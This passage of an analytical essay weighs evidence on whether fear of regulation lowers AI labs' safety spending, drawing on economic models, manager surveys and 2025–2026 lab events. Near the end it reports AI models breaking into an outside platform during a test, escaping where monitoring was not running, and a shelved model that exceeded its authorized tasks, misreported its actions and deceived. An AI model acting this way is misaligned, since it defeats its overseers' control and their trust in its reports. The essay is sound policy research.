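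The EPA also ran a voluntary program for the industry, with free audits and technical help. Over the whole period, joining it made little or no difference to emissions. Average emissions fell by only 7 percent at the 65 plants that joined, though these plants were cleaner on average to begin with. After 1999, members made larger cuts than nonmembers, once the researchers accounted for other differences between the plants. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that members may have wanted to show regulators real results as the threat grew.

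The link between the threat and the cuts is weaker than it looks, because the threat is measured as a share of the plant's emissions. Suppose a plant emits 60 pounds of chemicals threatened with regulation and 40 pounds of others. If it cuts the threatened chemicals to 20 pounds for any reason, its total emissions fall from 100 pounds to 60 and the threatened share falls from 60 to 33 percent. Both would fall together even if the owner had never heard of the proposed rule. The researchers also had no production figures, so they couldn't tell a cleaner plant from one that had lost customers. Still, an industry with good reason to expect ruin reduced its pollution while it waited for the rule, which is the opposite of what the simple claim about AI labs implies.

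Companies sometimes act voluntarily even when there is little threat of regulation. By 2004, as Lyon and Maxwell note, 28 large companies had promised through the Chicago Climate Exchange to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, although the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) also notes that voluntary agreements between companies and governments are not uncommon where regulatory threats are weak. A lab's voluntary safety spending is therefore poor evidence that it fears regulation.

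A metal-finishing plant that spends a month installing cleaner equipment doesn't risk losing a technology race, as an AI lab might if it spent a month on safety. The pollution studies can therefore show that companies sometimes do more when a law is threatened, but not whether they would still do so under the kind of competition that frontier labs face.

### A race without a regulator

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an influential early model of AI developers skimping on safety, includes only that kind of competition. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the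 winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

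s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and e is how much a team minds a rival winning. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

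More surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities raises the chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if each learns both teams' capabilities. A weak team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being cautious. Sharing discoveries, however, slows the labs in Gan's model. If they all immediately publish what they learn about how to build stronger models, nobody can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

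People in a laboratory experiment behaved somewhat like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that players took more risks when they were behind and after their opponent had taken risks, though the data didn't support the hypotheses registered in advance.

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no regulation or expectation of it, so it can't show that fear of regulation lowers safety. It does suggest that arguing against regulation by pointing to competition could lower safety. An executive who keeps telling legislators that losing to China would be a catastrophe may come to believe it, which in the model means a higher e. With two teams and μ at 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent. The argument would then make labs less careful even if it never changed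 a legislator's vote. However, nobody has measured e for a real lab, and executives who already hated losing may not come to hate it much more.

The model also leaves out money. A team can become safer only by slowing down, so a rich team gets no advantage from being able to hire more safety researchers. That fits the argument about delay, but the model doesn't cover a lab that could buy more safety without slowing down.

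### A market without a race

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a paper from October, describes a market in which competition can raise safety spending. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost an agency money through a damaged reputation or a fine. The provider pays for some safety training first, and then each agency negotiates its fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. An agency's cost per unit of business, before it pays the provider, is

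c = a + b / N^β

N is the total amount of useful safety training the model has had from the provider and the agency. More training can reduce the second term of the cost, but a stays the same. β describes how quickly training reduces the cost.

The agencies spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but its fees recover only part of the benefit. If frontier labs resemble Tsoy's provider, they could underinvest in safety even without racing anyone or fearing any law.

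Regulation generally raises safety spending in this model. A minimum standard makes companies spend more unless they already meet it, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Heavier fines for accidents increase b. As long as the agencies do some of the training themselves, the amount of safety training, N, grows in proportion to b^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, fines that doubled b would raise N by about 41 percent.

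Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a model, because the model's maker then leaves the safety work to them. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition.

One of Tsoy's extensions makes the provider liable for accidents too. This makes safety training more valuable, because the training can now prevent more costs. But it also reduces everyone's profits, and companies that expect to sell less have less reason to make each sale safer. The incentive to invest depends on b multiplied by a measure of how profitable the business is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.05 and profitability is 0.8, so the product is 0.04. A liability that adds 0.01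 to b without changing profitability raises the product to 0.048. If the liability also covers accidents that no training could prevent, and profitability falls to 0.6, the product is only 0.036 and safety spending falls.

As in the two-lab game, the belief's effect on safety spending depends on whether safety work can reduce the regulatory burden that executives fear. The same executive may fear both being fined if the lab's model does harm, which safety work could make less likely, and being held up for months whatever the lab does.

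In Tsoy's model, companies know the rules and correctly predict what they will cost. The model therefore leaves out mistaken beliefs, uncertain legislation and lobbying. A researcher could add beliefs by replacing the true fines with the fines executives expect. Executives who overestimated the fines for preventable accidents would then overspend on safety. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and omits catastrophic risks, the main subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

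Tsoy's model also leaves out the race between labs. Tsoy briefly considers several competing providers and concludes that their fees would fall while safety spending stayed the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The results differ mainly because Tsoy's providers gain nothing by being first.

Frontier labs sell chatbots to businesses and also race one another to build stronger AI, so each theoretical model describes part of what they do. Fear of regulation could then have different effects within one company. The prospect of fines might lead it to spend more on preventing bad advice and toxic answers, which its customers also want it to prevent. But if the same company expected a new law to delay its next release, it might cut short its tests for rare catastrophes to release the system before the law took effect.

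## Surveys and experiments on managers and lab staff

One way to test whether fear of regulation changes budgets is to describe a regulation to some managers but not to others, and compare what they plan to spend. Four researchers did almost exactly this in August 2019. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports the managers' plans for budgets and hiring as well as their views on ethics. A later version by the same four researchers, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on ethics and the adoption of AI. This seems to be the closest published experiment to the claim about frontier labs, although these managers worked in health care, retail and transport, where companies mostly buy AI rather than build it.

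### What the managers read

The researchers recruited managers through a SurveyMonkey panel and received 2,610 responses. They dropped people who weren't managers, worked for a company with fewer than 50 employees, admitted they hadn't paid full attention or finished implausibly fast. That left 1,245 managers, about 15 percent of them chief executives or other top executives. Panel members volunteer to answer surveys, so they may differ from other managers.

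Everyone first read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting from it. The control group then read that managers would need to think about strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The other four groups read about the law instead:

- **General law:** the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, under which companies would disclose how they build and use AI and report its effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency.
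- **Agency rules:** the plans of the regulator for the manager's own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration's proposal to examine AI products before companies sell them.
- **Existing law:** a reminder that the law on negligence, employment and civil rights already applied to AI.
- **Privacy law:** the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was due to take effect in 2020.

Each manager then estimated how many business processes would use AI in the following year, from zero to ten or more. They set an AI budget and divided it among six categories. They also rated the importance of five ethical issues and predicted how AI would change their staff numbers.

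### More concern about safety, less AI

The table shows how each group differed from the control group, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate at least twice its standard error would be unlikely if the message had no effect. The budget shares are in percentage points. The figures for safety and for hiring managers come from a statistical model of the ratings and are in standard deviations of the underlying attitude.

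| Message | Processes using AI | Importance of safety | Budget share for strategy | Budget share for research | Budget share for training | Hiring of managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | −0.55 (0.26) | +0.24 (0.09) | +3.0 (1.2) | +0.1 (2.1) | −2.3 (1.3) | +0.13 (0.10) |
| Agency rules | −0.39 (0.25) | +0.30 (0.10) | +2.2 (1.2) | −0.3 (1.8) | −1.5 (1.2) | +0.10 (0.09) |
| Existing law | −0.62 (0.25) | +0.25 (0.10) | +2.7 (1.4) | +0.3 (2.3) | −2.0 (1.3) | +0.24 (0.10) |
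| Privacy law | −0.44 (0.20) | +0.19 (0.10) | +0.4 (1.2) | +0.6 (1.9) | −1.7 (1.0) | +0.21 (0.10) |

The average manager planned to use AI in 3.4 processes, so the general-law message reduced planned adoption by about 16 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, ranging from almost no reduction to about one process fewer.

All four messages made managers rate safety as more important. If a manager in the control group had a 50 percent chance of giving safety the top rating, any of the messages would have raised that chance to about 60 percent. The results for other issues were less consistent. Managers who read about existing law or the privacy law rated privacy as more important, and those who read about agency rules rated transparency as more important. There was weaker evidence of an effect on concern about bias, and concern about layoffs didn't clearly change.

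The four results on safety are less convincing than they look, because the researchers compared all four groups with the same control group of about 240 managers. If those managers happened to care unusually little about safety, every message would seem to have worked. The researchers also made nearly 90 comparisons in their main analysis. About four would reach the usual 5 percent significance level by chance alone, but about 13 did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

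### Where the budget went

Lee and colleagues conclude that information about regulation makes companies "think". Managers who read about the general law allocated 3 percentage points more of their budget to developing an AI strategy, which received about 15 percent on average. They planned to spend less on training employees and buying AI software, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

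None of the six categories was safety. The questionnaire described the strategy category as work to fit AI into the company's business strategy, while the abstract of the published version describes it as "including ethical issues". A manager who moved money into strategy might have been planning a safety review, or might have wanted a consultant to explain the law, which would be compliance spending. The extra 3 points therefore can't count as safety investment.

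The share for research hardly changed, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 4 percentage points in either direction. That margin is wide for this question because Anthropic's entire safety share was about 6 percent of its research compute.

The total AI budget didn't clearly change either. Among managers who budgeted at least $10,000, those who read about agency rules planned to spend more, but the true increase could be anything from zero to a doubling.

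Managers who read about existing law or the privacy law planned to hire more managers. The working paper's abstract says they planned to hire fewer other workers as a result, but the estimates for other staff were small and none was statistically significant. Those who read about the privacy law planned to hire more managers without budgeting more for strategy, which doesn't fit the "think" explanation very well.

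At companies with less than $10 million in revenue, the general-law message reduced planned adoption by about a fifth and raised the strategy share by nearly 6 points. Larger companies showed no clear fall in planned adoption and no change in the strategy share, but they planned to spend about 5 points more on hiring people to run their AI systems. We would expect this difference if much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. Frontier labs are far larger than the companies in either group, so they would probably react more like the larger companies.

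After reading about the privacy law, managers at larger companies cut the share for AI research by about 5 percentage points, while managers at smaller companies raised it by about 6, so the changes roughly cancel out in the table. The cut at larger companies looks more like the feared drop in safety spending. But the category covered creating new AI products and processes, so a lab that made the same cut might be slowing its capability work without changing its safety work.

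### Thinking about a law that hasn't changed

The message reminding managers of existing law gives the most direct evidence on whether a belief has effects of its own. Negligence and employment law applied equally to managers who read the reminder and those who didn't, and the reminder changed no rule or cost. Yet it reduced planned adoption by about 18 percent, slightly more than news of a proposed law did. Thinking about regulation can therefore change a manager's plans even when the regulation stays the same.

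The managers may have forgotten about their liability and become better informed when they read about it, so the result doesn't show that they were exaggerating the danger. The experiment can't distinguish executives who avoid a risk because of an accurate reminder from those who panic over an exaggerated warning.

The message about agency rules that transport managers read was closer to competitive framing. It concerned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had called its own safety standards an unintended barrier to innovation in self-driving cars and preferred voluntary guidance to "regulations that could stifle innovation". The managers' ratings of safety rose by 0.57 standard deviations (standard error 0.22), and their planned adoption didn't fall. If criticism of regulation made managers careless about safety, their ratings of safety should have fallen.

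This result is interesting but fragile, because only about 230 managers in the experiment worked in transport, fewer than 50 for each message. The message also said regulation would be lighter and didn't mention rivals, so managers had no reason to fear that a competitor would benefit.

### From buyers of AI to makers of it

A hospital that worries about regulation can decide not to buy a diagnostic system, which saves money and avoids the system's risks. A frontier lab can't respond the same way because making AI is its business, so the fall in adoption is hard to apply to labs. It might correspond to a delayed release, which could count as safety investment, or to a product the lab drops because it expects too few buyers.

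*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary published by Brookings, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that regulation could slow companies that use AI while encouraging those that make it to invest in neglected fields. Safety might be such a field, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also acknowledge that they measured managers' intentions rather than their actions. A manager can rate safety as very important in a seven-minute survey without spending anything, and may feel some pressure to do so after reading about a safety law. When setting a real budget, the same manager would have to take the money for safety from somebody else.

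The managers also weren't told that a law would ruin their company or let a rival overtake it, as lab executives are. The experiment shows that information about rules can make managers more concerned about safety, but a lobbyist's warning about the same rules could have the opposite effect.

### What executives expect from regulation

Since 2019 many more executives have come to expect AI regulation to affect them. The employment law firm Littler surveyed 300 American business leaders for a report it released in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026) reports that 84 percent expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42 percent a year earlier. But an executive who expects an effect may welcome it, and an employment law firm's contacts probably worry more about hiring software than about catastrophic risks.

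Many executives also support some rules. Kislaya Prasad of the University of Maryland surveyed 885 American executives and middle managers around November 2023. About 75 percent supported a duty to be transparent about the use of AI, and about 72 percent supported a duty to explain automated decisions, according to Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*. Prasad chose respondents to provide a range of views across industries, so the percentages may not hold for American executives in general. A retailer may also support rules whose main costs would fall on its software supplier.

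### What lab staff say about competition

The largest public statement by lab employees is an open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. They wrote that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees signed, including senior executives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

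An early count allows a rough estimate of the share of employees who signed the letter, which wasn't a survey and so has no response rate. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures that Andrew Trask compiled on the evening of the letter's release, using LinkedIn for the number of employees at each company.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
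| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |

About 96 percent of these employees hadn't signed by then. Some surely disagreed with the letter, but others may not have seen it or may have worried about their jobs. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when 267 of its 1,134 signers were anonymous. The list includes recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Nearly half the signers worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so they were agreeing with their boss.

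The signers complained about competition and asked a government for help, which is almost the opposite of fearing that government will ruin their companies. Vie McCoy of OpenAI commented that recent events had shown that alignment needs more resources than people had thought, but none of the signers Mowshowitz quotes blames regulation for a shortage. McCoy does worry about ending up in a "bureaucratic hell", and OpenAI's Geoff Penington mentions antitrust law as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Fear of antitrust law could reduce safety investment quite directly if it stopped labs from agreeing to wait for each other.

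Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed, resigned in September with a public warning. Fortune (2026) describes the theory behind such racing as a belief that the responsible company should get there first because no rival will act as responsibly. Two current employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had written. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, but his confirmation was about how dangerous staff think AI could be. People who resign in protest are also an unusual group, and their accounts contain no figures for safety budgets.

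More systematic evidence may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, is running at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions are about raising concerns, including what stops people from speaking up, and do not cover budgets or regulation. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI plans to screen out impostors partly by asking about details that only people inside these companies would know. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them well but will make the results hard to compare between companies.

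Researchers outside the labs also think safety gets too little priority. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70 percent wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey used two versions of the question. In the version whose examples of safety research included common, less serious problems such as biased decisions, about as many experts wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more".

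### Messages about a race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the race with China is a central argument for limiting American regulation. No published experiment seems to have tested arguments like this on managers or lab staff, so most of the evidence comes from the general public.

In an older experiment from GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages barely changed their preferences, but agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent among those who read a warning about the dangers of such a race. Talk of a race can therefore make people more cautious if it emphasizes the danger.

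Voters don't seem to find the threat from China decisive. In an April 2026 survey by Change Research, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The survey presented this trade-off to everyone, so it can't show how many voters the mention of China turned against stricter rules. In an experiment in seven countries that randomly varied the features of proposed rules, people on average preferred rules that favored safety over innovation (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

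Answers also depend on the options a survey offers. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group, support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose standards for the centers instead. Executives might likewise seem more hostile to regulation when they can choose only between a rule and no rule than when they can suggest a cheaper rule.

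IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey in which 61 percent of national security leaders thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached the highest level they would accept while still pursuing American leadership in AI. These leaders don't decide how a lab divides its chips, but they may influence the laws that a lab expects.

Fernández Domingos and Han put people in a position closer to that of a lab. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them to act as companies in a technology race. In every round, a player who chose Safe moved one step, while a player who chose Unsafe moved one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The leader at the end won 100 points, but winners could lose everything they had earned. The probability of that loss rose with their share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

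Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent did not detectably change how often people chose Unsafe. Their opponent's last move mattered more. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers caution against reading this unplanned finding as cause and effect, and they never varied the competition or mentioned regulation. But if the pattern is real, a warning about regulation might do the most harm by convincing a lab that its rivals are about to cut back on safety.

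### An experiment on the framing itself

A researcher could test that possibility by adding a rule to a similar game and varying only how the rule is described. Two players each run an AI company with 100 tokens. The rule requires each player to spend 5 tokens on an outside audit. Each then divides the other 95 between development, which raises the chance of winning a cash prize, and safety testing, which lowers the chance of an accident. An accident wipes out the player's earnings and also takes money from a fund for charity, since a real accident would hurt people outside the company. A player who spends more on safety therefore gives up some chance of winning real money.

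The researcher assigns players at random to one of three descriptions of the rule, all of the same length:

- **Neutral:** how the audit works and when it takes place.
- **Competitive:** a warning, quoted from a real politician or executive, that such rules let rivals take the lead.
- **Paperwork:** an equally harsh complaint about bureaucracy that doesn't mention rivals.

Before dividing their tokens, all players must correctly answer that the audit costs 5 tokens and that their opponent pays the same. Without this check, the competitive warning might reduce safety spending only by making the rule seem more expensive. Players might also cut safety testing because regulation in general irritates them, and the paperwork message controls for this. The results would support the claim about competitive framing only if the competitive message lowered safety spending more than either of the other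 messages did.

After dividing their tokens, the players would predict how many their opponent had spent on safety, with a bonus for accuracy. If the competitive message lowered both safety spending and these predictions, it would probably be reducing spending by making players distrust their rivals. If it lowered spending but not the predictions, the researcher would have to look for another explanation.

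The number of players needed in each group depends on how much their choices vary:

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of safety spending, and δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level. In Lee and colleagues' data, the share for strategy had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If safety spending varied as much, detecting a difference of 3 tokens would require 392 players in each group, or 1,176 in all, slightly fewer than the number of managers they recruited in 2019.

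Frontier labs have too few suitable people for this. If all 1,095 signers in Trask's count took part, and one in twenty controlled a budget, the researcher would have about 55 budget-holders. If they were split between only the neutral and competitive messages, the smallest detectable difference would be about 11 tokens. Each person could instead make two decisions in random order, one for each message, about two equally costly rules. If a person's two decisions had a correlation of 0.8, 55 people would be enough to detect a difference of about 3.6 tokens. But people who see both messages may guess the experiment's purpose.

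A lab could run a more realistic version during its own planning. Before team leads request computing power for the next quarter, the lab would send them a memo about a new reporting duty. Every memo would include the same text of the law and the same estimate of its cost. Half would add a neutral summary, and half would add a warning that the company could lose its lead because of the duty. The researcher would compare how much compute the teams requested, received and used for safety work. Because team leads talk to each other, the lab would have to give everyone in a department the same version. It should also tell everyone about the experiment before making the final allocation, so that no safety team loses chips because of a misleading memo.

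## What labs did when safety and competition conflicted

Without an experiment inside a lab, the best evidence is what labs have done when caution could have put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. In 2025 and 2026, labs sometimes weakened a safety promise or held back a model. They usually gave a reason, though it may have been incomplete or false. A lab that cut its safety work because of regulation would have some incentive to say so, since the cut would be a good argument against the regulation, but it might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

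### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to improve AI itself. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each ability. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if a model reaches Critical.

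A clause on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering the requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

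The reasoning is that safeguards accomplish less when an unguarded alternative exists. Suppose 100 people want an AI's help with an attack, and 95 of them could get it from the rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards would stop at most five of them, while still slowing legitimate customers. But this reasoning assumes that attackers find the two models about equally useful. It also relies on OpenAI to estimate the total risk impartially, even though the company would profit from a low estimate.

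OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That condition is weak by itself. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI scored 90 when a rival released a model that scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the condition. If every careful lab had the same clause, they could all end up just above the least careful one. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

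Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements. Anthropic had included a similar exception in its own policy in October 2024. Both clauses depend on a rival's behavior, and neither company gave regulation as the reason. The clauses only permit changes, so they don't show that either lab spent less on safety.

### Anthropic's revised policy

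Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the second version, the company had to hold back a sufficiently dangerous model until matching safeguards were in place, and it could lower that standard only if the exception for a rival's behavior applied. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding measures, such as security against the best-funded government hackers, now depend on others acting too.

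Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation. It had hoped its policy would encourage binding rules for everyone, but no federal rules had come. Anthropic thus blamed its rivals and too little regulation, whereas we would expect complaints about too much if fear of regulation led labs to spend less on safety.

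Anthropic lobbies for regulation, which gives it a motive to explain a retreat this way. Although the company weakened its promise, its safety spending could have risen, because the same revision introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which includes expensive security projects.

### Rivals and officials in the prospectus

Rivals play an even larger role in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. An executive who believed that would have a reason to favor capability research under any set of laws. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't otherwise slow down unless the industry does.

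The passages about government describe a different fear, that the government will punish Anthropic for being cautious. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions.

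Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or abandon purchases.

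Fear of officials could therefore directly reduce safety, because a lab can avoid this sort of punishment by dropping the restriction that caused it. Anthropic kept its restriction and told investors that it expects to continue its political advocacy. Executives at other labs may have learned from the dispute that restrictions can get a lab punished, but a lab that decided against a restriction for that reason would be unlikely to announce it.

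A prospectus is better evidence than an essay in one way, because a company can be liable for misleading investors. But companies also list almost every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The warnings show that its lawyers thought these risks were worth mentioning, but they are weak evidence of how much those risks worry the people who allocate its chips.

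### OpenAI slows down in August

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Separately, OpenAI found signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, presents both developments as the background to the company's new safeguards.

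OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that checks everything a model generates and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring hadn't been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated that model.

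The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a lab could do about a sixth less of that work. If the covered work took 30 percent of a lab's research compute, a figure made up for illustration, monitoring would need another 6 percent, about as much as all the safety work Anthropic reported for a week in July. Even if the covered share were much smaller, monitoring would still be a large use of compute for safety.

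OpenAI accepted these costs without waiting for its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's investors were already impatient. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, says that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. The timing of the pause suggests that OpenAI didn't care only about competition.

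There are less flattering explanations for the pause. 刘 reports that some people online suspected labs would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Altman said he still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the immediate loss of sales may have been small.

The threat of regulation may also have played a part. TechSpot points out that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. If the threat influenced OpenAI, it made the company more careful, just as labs in the two-lab game are more careful when a law is likely.

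The episode also shows how much discretion a lab has in applying its own framework. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept doing smaller-scale work on Astra while it decided whether the model qualified. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A strict reader could call this a loophole, though the company had delayed some of the work.

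### A shelved model

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). Jain also described high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

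Jain's reason was about the model, and she didn't mention rivals or regulation. But customers also dislike software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions, so OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. It could keep selling the predecessor in the meantime, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision would have shown more about the company's priorities if the shelved model had been both better and more dangerous.

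The news came a day before AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed the voluntary safety accord. OpenAI had an obvious reason to appear careful that week, but *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards, so the company may not have chosen the date.

OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that the stricter requirements it set for itself are slowing its releases. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that Altman thought moving the company's focus to safety would be worth the drawbacks, because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He may have meant the confidence of customers, legislators or both. A lab that worries about losing legislators' confidence has a reason to spend more on safety.

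### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic also held back. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

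Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and about 12 to 23 percent of a 6- to 12-month lead over China. Zuckerberg had warned in August that a delay of even one month could put American leadership at risk, and Anthropic voluntarily accepted a longer one.

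A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down alone. Anthropic may see raising its own standards as different from pacing the industry. An outsider relying on the prospectus probably wouldn't have predicted the delay, which is a good reason not to infer a lab's budget from its statements about competition.

As with the Mythos delay, how much Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on how it used its chips in the meantime. Amodei also announced this delay in an essay that proposed new legislation, and a company asking for rules is more persuasive if it has already made a sacrifice. He could have had that advantage in mind and also wanted a safer model.

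### What changed when the laws took effect

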